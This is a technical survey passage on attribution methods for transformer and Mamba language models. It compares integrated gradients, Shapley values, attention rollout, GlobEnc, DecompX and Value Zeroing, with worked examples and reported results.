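For each neuron, the method multiplies every token's number by the same factor, the neuron's actual output divided by its actual input. The frozen divisor in layer normalization works the same way. The tokens keep their proportions within a neuron, but the map changes because the factor differs between neurons. With ReLU, the factor is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, so a token loses credit when the neurons it influenced most are off.

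The sum includes the biases, but no token is credited with them. If two tokens contribute 3 and 1 to a ReLU neuron and the bias is −2, the output is 2, but the tokens are still credited with 3 and 1.

### Three rules for one neuron

Other rules for dividing the output are equally reasonable. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the inputs one at a time and averages the change each one makes across all possible orders. A removal test removes one input and measures how far the output falls.

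A ReLU neuron with no bias that receives +3 from one token and −2 from another outputs 1. Along the path of integrated gradients, the sum of the inputs is always positive, so the slope is always 1 and the credits are 3 and −2. For the Shapley value, the +3 token adds 3 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 2. The −2 token adds 0 if it comes first and −2 if it comes second, an average of −1. Removing the +3 token lowers the output from 1 to 0, an effect of 1, and removing the −2 token raises it from 1 to 3, an effect of −2.

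| Rule | Inputs +3 and −2 (output 1) | Inputs +3 and −4 (output 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 3 and −2 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| Removal | 1 and −2 | 0 and −3 |

By size, the first token's share of the credit is 60 percent under integrated gradients, 67 percent under the Shapley value and 33 percent under removal. In the last column, the second token switches the neuron off. Integrated gradients assign the second token no credit for this, although the output would be 3 without that token.

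The choice of rule makes no difference for an attention head whose weights are held fixed. The head's output is a sum, so removing a term changes the output by exactly that term, and neither the order nor the path matters. The feed-forward part of the map therefore depends on a rule that the attention part does not need. If a cell's value is larger in the map after the feed-forward network than in the map before it, some of the increase may come from the rule.

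Kobayashi and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the Shapley value and found similar estimates of how much each component changes the map. However, they tested only ten short inputs on the two-layer BERT-tiny. Computing an exact Shapley value requires evaluating every combination of tokens, which took more than 15 minutes for a 15-token sentence, compared with less than a second for integrated gradients. The two methods agreed on averages over whole maps, so individual cells could still differ. The comparison did not include removal, the rule that reverses the ranking in the example.

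### How much the map changes

The main experiments covered 11 models of the BERT family (BERTs of six sizes, three more copies of BERT-base with different random seeds, and two RoBERTas) and two small models that predict the next word, GPT-2 and OPT. The texts were the 992 Wikipedia passages from the earlier studies and 872 sentences from movie reviews. For each component, Kobayashi and colleagues computed the map before and after it, ranked the cells of each map by size, and calculated the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two. They report the change as $1 - \rho$, which is 0 if the cells keep their order.

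| Average change over layers, Wikipedia text | BERT-base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Layer normalization | 0.27 | 0.38 |

The feed-forward network clearly affects the map, more in some layers than in others. In BERT-base, the largest changes were in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. In GPT-2, they were in the early layers. Other models of each kind showed roughly the same pattern.

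Normalization changes the map more than the feed-forward network does, which is surprising because normalization only rescales. The way the change is measured may partly explain this. Normalization divides every cell in a row by the same number, but that number differs between rows, and the correlation ranks the cells of all rows together. Dividing one row by 2 and another by 20 therefore changes the ranking even if every token keeps its share. The figures for the two models may also not be comparable. Nearly half the cells in every GPT-2 map are zero because a token cannot draw on later tokens. If the correlation includes those cells, as its definition implies, they make the maps look more alike than they are.

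The researchers rescaled both maps so that each column summed to 1, then subtracted the earlier map from the later one to find which pairs of tokens gain the most from the feed-forward network. Many of the top pairs are linguistically related. In the first layer of BERT, they include "soap" and "opera", "art" and "deco", and pieces of the same word. In layer 11, many are two occurrences of the same word. In the third layer of GPT-2, "than" draws more on "rather". Frequent co-occurrence does not explain the pattern, since its correlation with the gain was only 0.06 to 0.14 in BERT-base. One of the researchers sorted the top 50 pairs of each layer into categories by hand, so the examples are more reliable than the exact proportions in each category.

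### Redundant computation, or an effect of measuring length?

Most of this change disappears before the next layer. Kobayashi and colleagues compared the map before the feed-forward network with the maps after each later step, and found that the difference grew and then shrank to a low value. They call this cancellation and suggest that some of the processing in a transformer layer is redundant.

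One cause is the residual connection. In most layers the vector it adds back is more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output, so the old map outweighs the new one. This "cancellation" describes the map, not the computation, because the sum $x + f(x)$ still contains all of $f(x)$. Even a short addition in the right direction can decide which word the model predicts.

The output of the feed-forward network has very large values in a few dimensions. The normalization weights $\gamma$ tend to be small in those dimensions, so normalization tends to shrink these values relative to the rest. In the BERT-base layers where the feed-forward network has a large effect on the map, the correlation between the weights and the size of the output was between −0.45 and −0.78. In GPT-2 it was between −0.22 and −0.59. (GPT-2 is pre-norm, so the normalization here is the one at the start of the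 next layer.) The relation was much weaker in RoBERTa, with correlations between −0.28 and 0.01, though rank correlations there were stronger.

The researchers then ignored the 1 percent of dimensions with the smallest weights (about 8 of the 768 in either model) when measuring vector lengths. The average change due to the feed-forward network fell from 0.21 to 0.09 in BERT-base and from 0.15 to 0.02 in GPT-2.

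Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that the large values are "flags" for possible changes to the mixture of tokens, and that normalization usually cancels these changes by shrinking the values. On this view, the model changes the mixture and then undoes the change. A simpler explanation is that Euclidean length squares every entry, so these few dimensions can dominate it. If the next component shrinks those dimensions before using the vector, the length measured before the shrinking gives them far more weight than they have in the rest of the computation. The map would then change and change back because the scale of measurement changed, even if the feed-forward network had hardly altered the mixture that later components receive.

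The fall in GPT-2, from 0.15 to 0.02, fits this second explanation well. In BERT-base a change of 0.09 remains, so the feed-forward network there probably has some effect on the mixture that does not depend on the outliers. The outlier dimensions may also be useful, since Kovaleva and colleagues reported in 2021 that disabling a handful of them seriously damages BERT's performance. One could test the two explanations by repeating the measurement with a proximity score like ALTI's, or by measuring lengths only after multiplying by $\gamma$. Until someone does, the cancellation is weak evidence that one could remove or shrink the feed-forward network.

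### What no token map can show

When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that word is not in the input. Researchers often describe feed-forward networks as lookup tables that hold such facts in their weights. A token map can show that "France" and "capital" activated the relevant neurons, but it has no row or column for $W_2$, which supplied the information. Instead, the cells for the two words grow by the length of the neurons' output vector, as if the words had supplied it.

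Multiplying $W_2$ by a rotation matrix changes the direction of every output vector but not its length. Every cell of the map taken directly after the feed-forward network would therefore stay the same, even though the network would write different vectors into the residual stream. For an attention head, we can at least say that the content came from the source token, transformed by the value and output matrices, whereas a cell for a feed-forward network mainly shows which token triggered the content.

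The biases, now including $b_2$, are missing from this map too, as they are from the map of the attention block.

### Integrated gradients for whole blocks

Suzuki and colleagues apply integrated gradients to larger units in *LIG* (layer-wise integrated gradients). One unit runs from the token vectors to the output of each attention head. The other runs from the head outputs to the end of the layer and includes the attention output matrix, the feed-forward network, and both normalizations. The method reduces each output vector to one number, its distance from the output at the baseline, and divides that number among the inputs.

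Unlike norm-based analysis, this method lets the attention weights change as the token vectors move along the path from the baseline, so a token can get credit for attracting attention as well as for the vector it supplies. Attention now requires a rule and a baseline, just as the feed-forward network does. The two parts are therefore treated more alike, but both explanations depend on the choice of rule and baseline.

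To see how much the choice of baseline matters, the researchers multiplied the attention and feed-forward scores along each path, summed the results over heads, and compared them with integrated gradients applied to the whole layer at once. They tested this on BERT-base with 1,700 newspaper sentences. When the whole-layer scores and the attention scores both used the output token's own vector as the baseline, the average distance between the two sets of shares was 0.214. When the whole-layer scores used a baseline of zeros, the best combination had a distance of 0.769. Switching between two baselines for the feed-forward part changed the distance by at most about 0.001.

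Suzuki and colleagues caution against ranking distances across different whole-layer references, so 0.214 cannot simply be read as better than 0.769. The low distance may come from using each token's own vector as the baseline. This baseline gives a token no credit for its own output, so the two maps cannot differ on the diagonal. When they filled in the diagonal of both maps with estimates, the smallest distance was 0.784. One likely reason is that the combined score follows only routes through the heads and holds the residual input fixed, whereas the whole-layer score includes the residual connection. If so, the attention and feed-forward scores would match the whole-layer score for context tokens but not for a token's contribution to its own output.

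### Recurrent layers as implicit attention

Some language models replace attention with a recurrent layer, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state. In Mamba, the best-known design of this kind, each channel (one entry of the token vectors) has its own state $h$:

$$h_i = A_i h_{i-1} + B_i x_i, \qquad y_i = C_i h_i$$

The matrix $A_i$ determines how much of the old state survives, $B_i$ what the current token adds, and $C_i$ what the layer reads out. Mamba computes all three from the input. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, substituted the formula into itself until the state disappeared:

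$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right) B_j$$

The number $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ acts as an attention weight. $C_i$ acts like a query and $B_j$ like a key, and the product between them is the decay accumulated over the tokens in between. If a state keeps 90 percent of its content at each step, a token 10 positions back has 35 percent of its original weight, and a token 50 positions back has 0.5 percent. The formula is exact for a given text. As with attention weights, it takes $A$, $B$ and $C$ as given and does not show which tokens determined them.

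These weights are on a different scale from attention weights because they can be negative and, without a softmax, a row can have any total. Each layer also has far more maps. Vision-Mamba-Tiny, a small image model, has one for each of its 384 channels, while a similar transformer has one for each of its three heads. Ali and colleagues average the channels to get one map per layer, but opposite weights, such as 0.5 and −0.5 in two channels, then cancel. Like raw attention weights, $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$ does not include the size of what it multiplies.

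To display Mamba maps beside transformers' softmax weights, Ali and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each Mamba map to a common range. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) similarly divides each row by its largest absolute value. It reports that a Mamba model with a billion parameters attends mostly to nearby tokens, while the first layers of a comparable transformer spread their attention evenly. Such maps can support claims about the shape of attention, but they can't show which layer moved more information, because rescaling removes the magnitudes.

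A Mamba layer contains more than the recurrence. Before it, a short convolution blends each token with its neighbors, followed by the activation function SiLU. After it, the layer multiplies the result by a gate, a second set of numbers computed from the current token. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, wrote all of these as matrices and multiplied them into one map per channel:

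$$H = G\,\tilde{\alpha}\,Z\,M$$

$M$ is the convolution, and $Z$ and $G$ are diagonal matrices that hold the actual values of the activation's scaling factor and the gate. The later Mamba-2 adds another diagonal matrix for a normalization step. The same approach works for two other recurrent designs, Griffin and RWKV. The approach leaves out biases and the linear layers that do not mix tokens.

Wolf and colleagues tested whether the extra parts matter by using the maps to separate objects from their background in photographs. They combined each map with gradients for the predicted class and measured the percentage of pixels correctly classified as object or background.

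| Parts included in the map | Pixels classified correctly |
|---|---|
| All | 79.6% |
| All but the activation | 79.3% |
| All but the gate | 75.1% |
| All but the convolution | 70.0% |
| Recurrence only | 72.4% |

The full map is best, but the map without the convolution is worse than a map of the recurrence alone, so adding components does not always improve a map. Researchers found the same when they added the residual connection to BERT's maps.

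*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) helps explain why the convolution matters so much, at least for one artificial task. The model sees pairs of keys and values and must later return the value that belongs to a given key. In the trained models, the convolution shifted each key by one position, lining it up with its value. The recurrence then compared the current query with the shifted key and returned the value. A map that leaves out the convolution would assign the key's influence to the neighboring token. The correct map is known for this task, and the trained models' implicit maps came close to it.

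### Exact and approximate splits

Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, split the output of a Mamba layer into one vector per token, so that norm-based analysis and ALTI apply to it. As with feed-forward networks, the activation function makes this difficult, because SiLU acts on a blend of several neighboring tokens. They applied SiLU to each token's part separately, although the results do not add up to the true value. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, the average error per layer rose from 0.21 in the first third of the model to 0.57 in the last third. They also trained a version without the activation, for which the split is exact, and it translated about as well.

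An exact split is also possible without retraining. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, $\text{SiLU}(s) = s \cdot \text{sigmoid}(s)$, and Wolf and colleagues fix this factor at its value for the full input. If the input is the sum of 3 and −2, the true output is 0.73. Applying SiLU to each part separately gives 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62. Multiplying each part by the fixed factor gives 2.19 and −1.46, which add up to 0.73. The factor is $g(s)/s$, so this is the same split that integrated gradients produce with a zero baseline. The same rule can therefore be used for a Mamba activation and a transformer's feed-forward activation.

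Drawing a gated layer also requires choosing how to divide credit between the gate and the signal it multiplies. If a gate of 2 multiplies a signal of 5, holding the gate fixed gives all 10 units of credit to the signal, whereas integrated gradients with a zero baseline give 5 to each. The feed-forward networks of the Llama models multiply two branches too, so comparing them with a Mamba layer is fair only if credit is divided the same way in both.

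Pitorro and Treviso's maps were still useful despite the error in their approximation. On word alignment in translation, their maps, which use vector lengths, had error rates of 35 to 52 percent in the best layer, compared with 69 to 85 percent for Ali and colleagues' averaged maps. Measuring whole vectors instead of averaging signed weights apparently mattered more than an exact split. The version without the activation had almost the same error rate (46 percent) as the original (47 percent).

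### Hybrid models

Many recent models combine a few attention layers with more recurrent ones, and a common format lets us draw a map for every layer that mixes tokens. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to speed up a 12-billion-parameter model that answers questions about videos. The method discards three quarters of the video tokens as they pass through the model's layers, so it needs an importance score for each token in both the attention layers and the recurrent Mamba layers.

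Scoring tokens in a Mamba layer only by the match between $B_j$ and $C_i$, without the decay, worked much better than using the more obvious score, the absolute value of the exact weight $\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}$. With the match score in the Mamba layers and ordinary attention weights in the attention layers, average accuracy was 61.98 percent, compared with 61.97 percent when the model kept all tokens. With the exact-weight score, average accuracy fell by up to 8.1 percentage points. The decay gave early video tokens almost no weight in some layers, regardless of their relevance to the question.

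The exact weight correctly measures what a token contributed to one output at one layer, but deciding which tokens to keep depends on what they could still contribute later. The two layer types' scores also have different units, since one is a softmax weight and the other is an average of absolute dot products. This did not matter because Jiang and colleagues only ranked tokens against each other within a layer. Using the scores to decide whether an attention layer or a Mamba layer relied more on a token would not have been justified.

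Even a full set of exact maps can fail to show how a hybrid model's layers work together. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has three recurrent layers for every attention layer, one attention layer looks up the answer by attending to the right pair. At the last position only, the researchers replaced the output of the three recurrent layers just before this attention layer with the output from a prompt that asked about a different key. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99 percent of cases. When they removed the original output instead, the share of attention on the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06, although later attention layers still recovered the answer.

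The recurrent layers had built the query that the attention layer used to search the list. The attention layer's map assigns the credit to the pair "mango=wood". A map of the recurrent layers can show which tokens went into the query. But each map takes its own layer's weights as given, so no cell in either map shows that the recurrent layers determined where the attention layer attended.

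## What happens when the maps of many layers are multiplied?

Each map so far covers a single layer. Its columns stand for the vectors that entered the layer, and after the first layer these vectors already mix information from several words. A map of layer 12 can show that the classification token drew on position 5, but not which words had contributed to position 5 by then. Researchers multiply the maps of all layers together to trace contributions back to the input words.

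Multiplying the maps treats each cell as a share. If half of token A's vector came from token B, and 40 percent of B's vector had come from token C one layer below, then 20 percent of A's vector came from C through B. Matrix multiplication adds up the shares from all such routes. The result is meaningful only if shares can be multiplied this way, which is true of money but not necessarily of attention weights or vector lengths.

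### Rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced the standard procedure, attention rollout. For each layer $l$, they average the attention weights of all heads into one map $\bar{A}_l$. They mix this map half and half with the identity matrix $I$, in which every token draws only on itself, and multiply the results:

$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\, \hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

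Abnar and Zuidema write the layer's output as $V + \bar{A}V = (\bar{A} + I)V$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection. Each row of $\bar{A} + I$ sums to 2, so they divide the matrix by 2 to make each row sum to 1. The weight of one half therefore comes from rescaling, not from a measurement of the model. The formula also leaves out the value and output matrices, normalization and the feed-forward network, and it weights every head equally, even when a head's output has a small norm.

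Their second method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the maximum flow from a token in an upper layer to each input word. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so a route with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has a capacity of 0.4, whereas rollout gives it 0.2. Attention flow requires a lot of computation, which grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens.

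The main test used a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether the next verb of a sentence should be singular or plural. It compared each method's scores with the drop in the model's confidence when a word is blanked out, and with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. A second test used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on movie reviews. The table shows rank correlations for the last layer.

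| Method | Blanking, small model | Gradients, small model | Gradients, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Both methods improve clearly on the last layer's weights in the small model, but hardly at all in DistilBERT. Without multiplication, the weights of the small model's first layer, where each position still holds its own word, had correlations of 0.69 and 0.53. Rollout over six layers was barely better.

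These models let every token attend to the whole text. Models that generate text let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods would favor the beginning of the text in such models. For example, in a text of two tokens, the first can attend only to itself. If the second gives half of its attention to the first in every layer, rollout assigns 25 percent of the second token to the first after one layer, and 97 percent after 12 layers. Attention sinks make this worse, since rollout includes their large attention weights but doesn't account for their short value vectors.

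*AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models. On a question-answering dataset, rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method. On images, rollout produced large artifacts at the last two image patches rather than at the beginning.

### Half-and-half over twelve layers

Kobayashi and colleagues found that the estimate of how much of itself a token keeps in each layer depends heavily on the assumed weight of one half. With that weight, the average mixing ratio of BERT-base's attention blocks is 48.6 percent, so a token keeps 51.4 percent of itself in each layer. With measured vector lengths and normalization, the ratio is 18.8 percent, so a token keeps 81.2 percent.

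Over 12 layers the difference compounds. In the first case, the path that never leaves its own token keeps $0.514^{12}$, or about 0.03 percent, of the weight. In the second, it keeps $0.812^{12}$, or about 8 percent. These figures differ by a factor of about 240, although they describe the same model. The calculation is only an illustration, since ratios of lengths are not probabilities and the ratio varies from layer to layer, but it shows that a modest error in each layer's map can become a very large error in the product.

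### Why the rows become alike

Repeated averaging makes things more alike. In a rollout, this means that the rows for different output tokens converge, until the map assigns nearly the same input words to every token. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measure how far this has gone with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool from the theory of random processes:

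$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{i,k} \sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if at least two tokens draw on entirely different words. They prove that if $v$ is the average row of a map with $d$ tokens, the distance from $v$ to the row furthest from it is between $\kappa(R)$ and $2\frac{d-1}{d}\kappa(R)$, measured as a sum of absolute differences. A small coefficient therefore means that the whole map is close to one row repeated $d$ times. Such a map still shows which words receive the most credit overall, but it shows little about which token used them.

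Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to estimate people's ages from 72 medical measurements, with one token for each measurement. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. The models still explained 69 to 70 percent of the variance in age at every depth.

Most of this decline comes from the formula's assumption that the residual connection has a weight of one half. If all tokens within each layer distribute their attention in the same way, only the term $\frac{1}{2}I$ distinguishes one row from another, and the coefficient for $L$ layers is exactly $2^{-L}$. This gives 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20. The measured values are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large at every depth. With a residual weight of 0.8, the same calculation would give about 0.01 for 20 layers, more than ten thousand times as much.

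Biccari and colleagues present their rollouts as a description of how attention spreads, not as an explanation of the model's predictions. The rollout's ranking of all 72 measurements had almost no correlation with the ranking from a gradient-based attribution method, although the two rankings shared half or more of their top six measurements on average.

They also give an upper limit for each layer, $\kappa(\hat{A}) \leq \frac{1}{2}(1 + \kappa(\bar{A}))$, and multiply these limits to get one for the whole rollout. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, worked out when a layer reaches its limit. This happens exactly when, for some pair of tokens $i$ and $j$ whose rows differ the most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it:

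$$\bar{A}_{ii} \geq \bar{A}_{ji} \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{A}_{jj} \geq \bar{A}_{ij}$$

The identity matrix adds weight to each token's own cell. Under this condition, the added weight increases the difference between the two rows. Otherwise it cancels part of it. In Rola's extreme example, two tokens attend only to each other:

$$\bar{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 \end{pmatrix}$$

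The rows of the attention map are as different as possible, so its coefficient and the limit for the mixed map are both 1. But the mixed map has identical rows, so its coefficient is 0.

Two tokens can have identical rows in the rollout but different vectors. Suppose that the value and output matrices in this example together multiply every vector by −1. After the residual connection, the first token has $x_1 - x_2$ and the second has $x_2 - x_1$. These vectors are exact opposites, even though both combine $x_1$ and $x_2$ in equal parts, as the rollout shows.

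### A collapsed map of a working model

Something similar happens in a real model. Rola computed rollouts for DINOv2, a family of image models that split a picture into patches and treat each patch as a token. For DINOv2-L, the largest model tested, the rollout over all 24 layers had a coefficient of 0.0022. By Biccari and colleagues' theorem, no row is more than 0.0044 from the average row. According to the map, then, every patch ends up with almost the same mixture of the picture.

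The patches' vectors are still distinct. Other systems use them to label the object at each pixel and to estimate depth from a single picture, which would be impossible if the patches were interchangeable. The error must therefore lie in the rollout. It omits the value matrices, the feed-forward networks and normalization, any of which could keep the vectors distinct. It also gives the residual connection a weight of one half, whereas DINOv2 scales each branch by learned factors.

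The 0.0022 coefficient comes from a rollout averaged over 512 images, and averaging can only lower the coefficient. But the average upper limit for a single image was 0.065, so the rows are close together for a typical image too.

In the three main DINOv2 models, Rola's condition held for all but 10 of 24,576 combinations of image and layer, counting only the image patches, whereas it held for 24 to 30 percent of random matrices. The limit for each separate layer was almost always exact, but the limit for all the layers together was still about 30 times too high (0.065 against 0.0022). Part of this gap comes from averaging over images. The rest arises because the coefficient of a product is usually far smaller than the product of the coefficients, so how strongly the layers together mix tokens can't be worked out just from how strongly each one does.

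Rollout is still used in its original form. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) favors it over gradient-based methods because the attention matrices are part of how the model routes information. That is true of the individual matrices, but DINOv2-L shows that it is not true of their product when so much of the computation happens outside them.

### Weighting the maps by gradients

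A plain average over heads ignores which heads matter, and rollout gives the same map whichever answer one wants to explain. To address both problems, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score of the chosen answer changes with that weight. They drop negative results, average over heads, and update a running map that starts as the identity matrix:

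$$\bar{A}_l = \text{mean}_h\, \max\left(\nabla A_l^h \odot A_l^h,\ 0\right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}_l R$$

The method has been very influential. But Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (GAE is their name for it), argue that the multiplication no longer makes sense. An attention weight is a proportion. Multiplied by its gradient, it becomes a contribution to the output and takes on the output's unit. For two layers, the final map is

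$$R = I + \bar{A}_1 + \bar{A}_2 + \bar{A}_2 \bar{A}_1$$

If the model predicts a length in meters, the two middle terms are in meters and the last is in square meters, so adding them is meaningless. Expressing the same prediction in centimeters would multiply the middle terms by 100 and the last by 10,000, which could change the ranking of the tokens.

Cui and Fan found that the method works in practice because the products are usually too small to matter. Across 5,000 photographs, the average cell of a weighted map in an image transformer was 0.00002. Adding up the layers' maps, without multiplying any, gave almost the same results in a test that removed tokens in order of importance. But the products aren't guaranteed to be small. When Cui and Fan multiplied the inputs of a three-layer toy model by 10,000, the largest product term reached 8.6 million, while the largest term in the simple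 sum was 496.

The finding also changes what the scores mean. If only the sum matters, the score of position 5 is the total credit it receives from the classification token across all layers. But by the later layers, the vector at position 5 is a blend of many patches, and the maps were multiplied to trace that blend back to the patches. Cui and Fan propose a replacement that adds up integrated gradients for each patch over the layers. They consider removal tests flawed, so they evaluate the new method only by the numerical error of the integration, which does not measure whether the method finds important patches more reliably.

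### Better maps in the product

Another repair keeps the multiplication but improves the maps being multiplied. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) replaced attention weights with the vector lengths used in norm-based analysis. Their maps cover both residual connections and both normalizations of a BERT layer, but not what the feed-forward network adds. Because the maps already include the residual connections, the method doesn't have to assume a weight of one half for them.

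They added these parts one at a time, multiplied the maps across all 12 layers of BERT-base, and compared the resulting word scores with a gradient-based score. The rank correlations for movie reviews were as follows.

| Map of each layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 |
| Attention weights, half-and-half residual | −0.24 |
| Attention weights, measured residual | 0.19 |
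| Lengths, attention only | 0.44 |
| Lengths, half-and-half residual | 0.48 |
| Lengths, measured residual | 0.73 |
| Lengths, measured residual, first normalization | −0.21 |
| GlobEnc (lengths, both residuals and both normalizations) | 0.77 |

The original formula does worst. Replacing its fixed weight with the measured one raises the correlation from −0.24 to 0.19, without changing anything else about the attention weights. Multiplying the maps also helps once they are good enough. GlobEnc's map of the last layer alone had a correlation of only 0.41, lower than that of its multiplied maps.

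The fall to −0.21 came from adding the first normalization, which made the map more complete but its scores useless. Adding the second restored them. Modarressi and colleagues traced this to the learned weights $\gamma$. Each normalization has a few extreme weights, and those of the first tend to be the opposite of those of the second in the same dimensions, so the researchers suspect that the two normalizations partly cancel. A map that stops between them measures vectors while a few dimensions are distorted, and multiplying 12 such maps compounds the error. Where a map begins and ends can therefore matter more than how many components it includes.

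All of these correlations are useful only if gradients are a reliable reference, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* reports that different gradient-based scores often disagree.

### Carrying vectors instead of numbers

However good the maps are, rollout reduces each contribution to a single number before passing it on. Suppose a word reaches the final token by two routes, as the vector (1, 0) through one position and as (−1, 0) through another. The vectors cancel, so the word contributes nothing, but multiplying maps of vector lengths adds the two contributions together. Rollout also passes on a word's share even when the next layer's value matrix turns the word's vector into zero.

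Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. At every layer, they write each token's vector as a sum with one part for each input word, $x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$, and send every part through the layer separately. With the attention weights fixed, attention acts on the parts like any other sum:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h\, x_{j \leftarrow k} W_V^h W_O^h$$

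DecompX uses the frozen divisor for normalization. For each neuron in the feed-forward network, it uses the factor $g(s)/s$, as integrated gradients does with a zero baseline. It divides the biases among the words in proportion to the size of the dot product between the bias and each word's part. After the last layer, the parts go through the classifier, which gives every word a positive or negative score for each possible answer. The words' scores for an answer add up to the model's actual score for that answer.

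The researchers compared methods by masking more and more of the highest-scoring words and averaging the fall in the predicted probability, so a larger average fall is better. The results below are for BERT-base on movie reviews (SST-2), logical inference (MNLI), question answering (QNLI) and hate speech (HateXplain).

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
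| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX without classifier | 0.288 | 0.591 | 0.380 | 0.435 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

The full method wins on all four datasets by a wide margin, but in most cases more of the gain came from including the classifier than from carrying vectors. The fairest test of carrying vectors compares GlobEnc with DecompX without the classifier, because both cover the layer's components and use lengths for the final score. Carrying vectors helped on three datasets and hurt on movie reviews, and ALTI, which relies on rollout, still did better than this version of DecompX on two of the four. Including the classifier changes what the method measures, from a word's share in the final vector to its effect on one particular answer, which is also what the masking test measures.

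Leaving out the feed-forward network also lowered the full method's result from 0.627 to 0.494 on movie reviews, but did not change it on question answering. Leaving out the biases hardly affected the ranking of words, but without them the scores no longer add up to the model's output.

DecompX still treats the attention weights and divisors as fixed, so it gives a word no credit for directing attention to other words. It also needs a vector where rollout needs one number. Modarressi and colleagues tested it only on English text classification and lacked the computing resources to test it on larger language models.

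### Measuring a layer by intervention

Value Zeroing needs no rule for splitting nonlinear functions, because it runs the layer again. If $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is token $i$'s new output once token $j$'s value vectors are zero, the score is

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\right)$$

The attention weights stay fixed because deleting the token entirely would change them for the other tokens, and the result would no longer describe the original computation.

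Changes of direction are not parts of a sum, so rescaling each row to add up to 1 does not turn the cells into shares. To cover the whole model, the experimenters multiplied the maps with rollout. Therefore, only the single-layer measurements are interventions, and combining the layers relies on the same assumption as before.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* also reports the whole-model test on the cue-word sentences for other methods and for BERT fine-tuned on the task. The table gives all the rank correlations with the blanking scores. The experimenters used rollout for all methods except the random and gradient-based ones.

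| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths, attention only | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths, attention and residual | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Lengths, attention, residual and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gradient × input / integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 |
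| DeepLift (another gradient-based method) | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Value Zeroing is the best method in both columns, but its correlations of 0.26 and 0.31 are low. GlobEnc, which agreed well with gradients on movie reviews, does no better than random scores here. The test itself may be partly responsible. If one word decides the answer, blanking any of the others has little effect, so their order in the reference ranking is mostly noise. That would lower the correlation of even a perfect method.

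Modarressi and colleagues raise a different objection, that blanking one word at a time misses words that can stand in for each other. In "The movie was great and amusing", for example, the model may not need "great" as long as "amusing" is there. In their own masking tests on RoBERTa, Value Zeroing did poorly for the whole model. The objection is weaker for the grammar sentences, which contain only one cue, but it suggests that the method's lead may not extend to other tasks.

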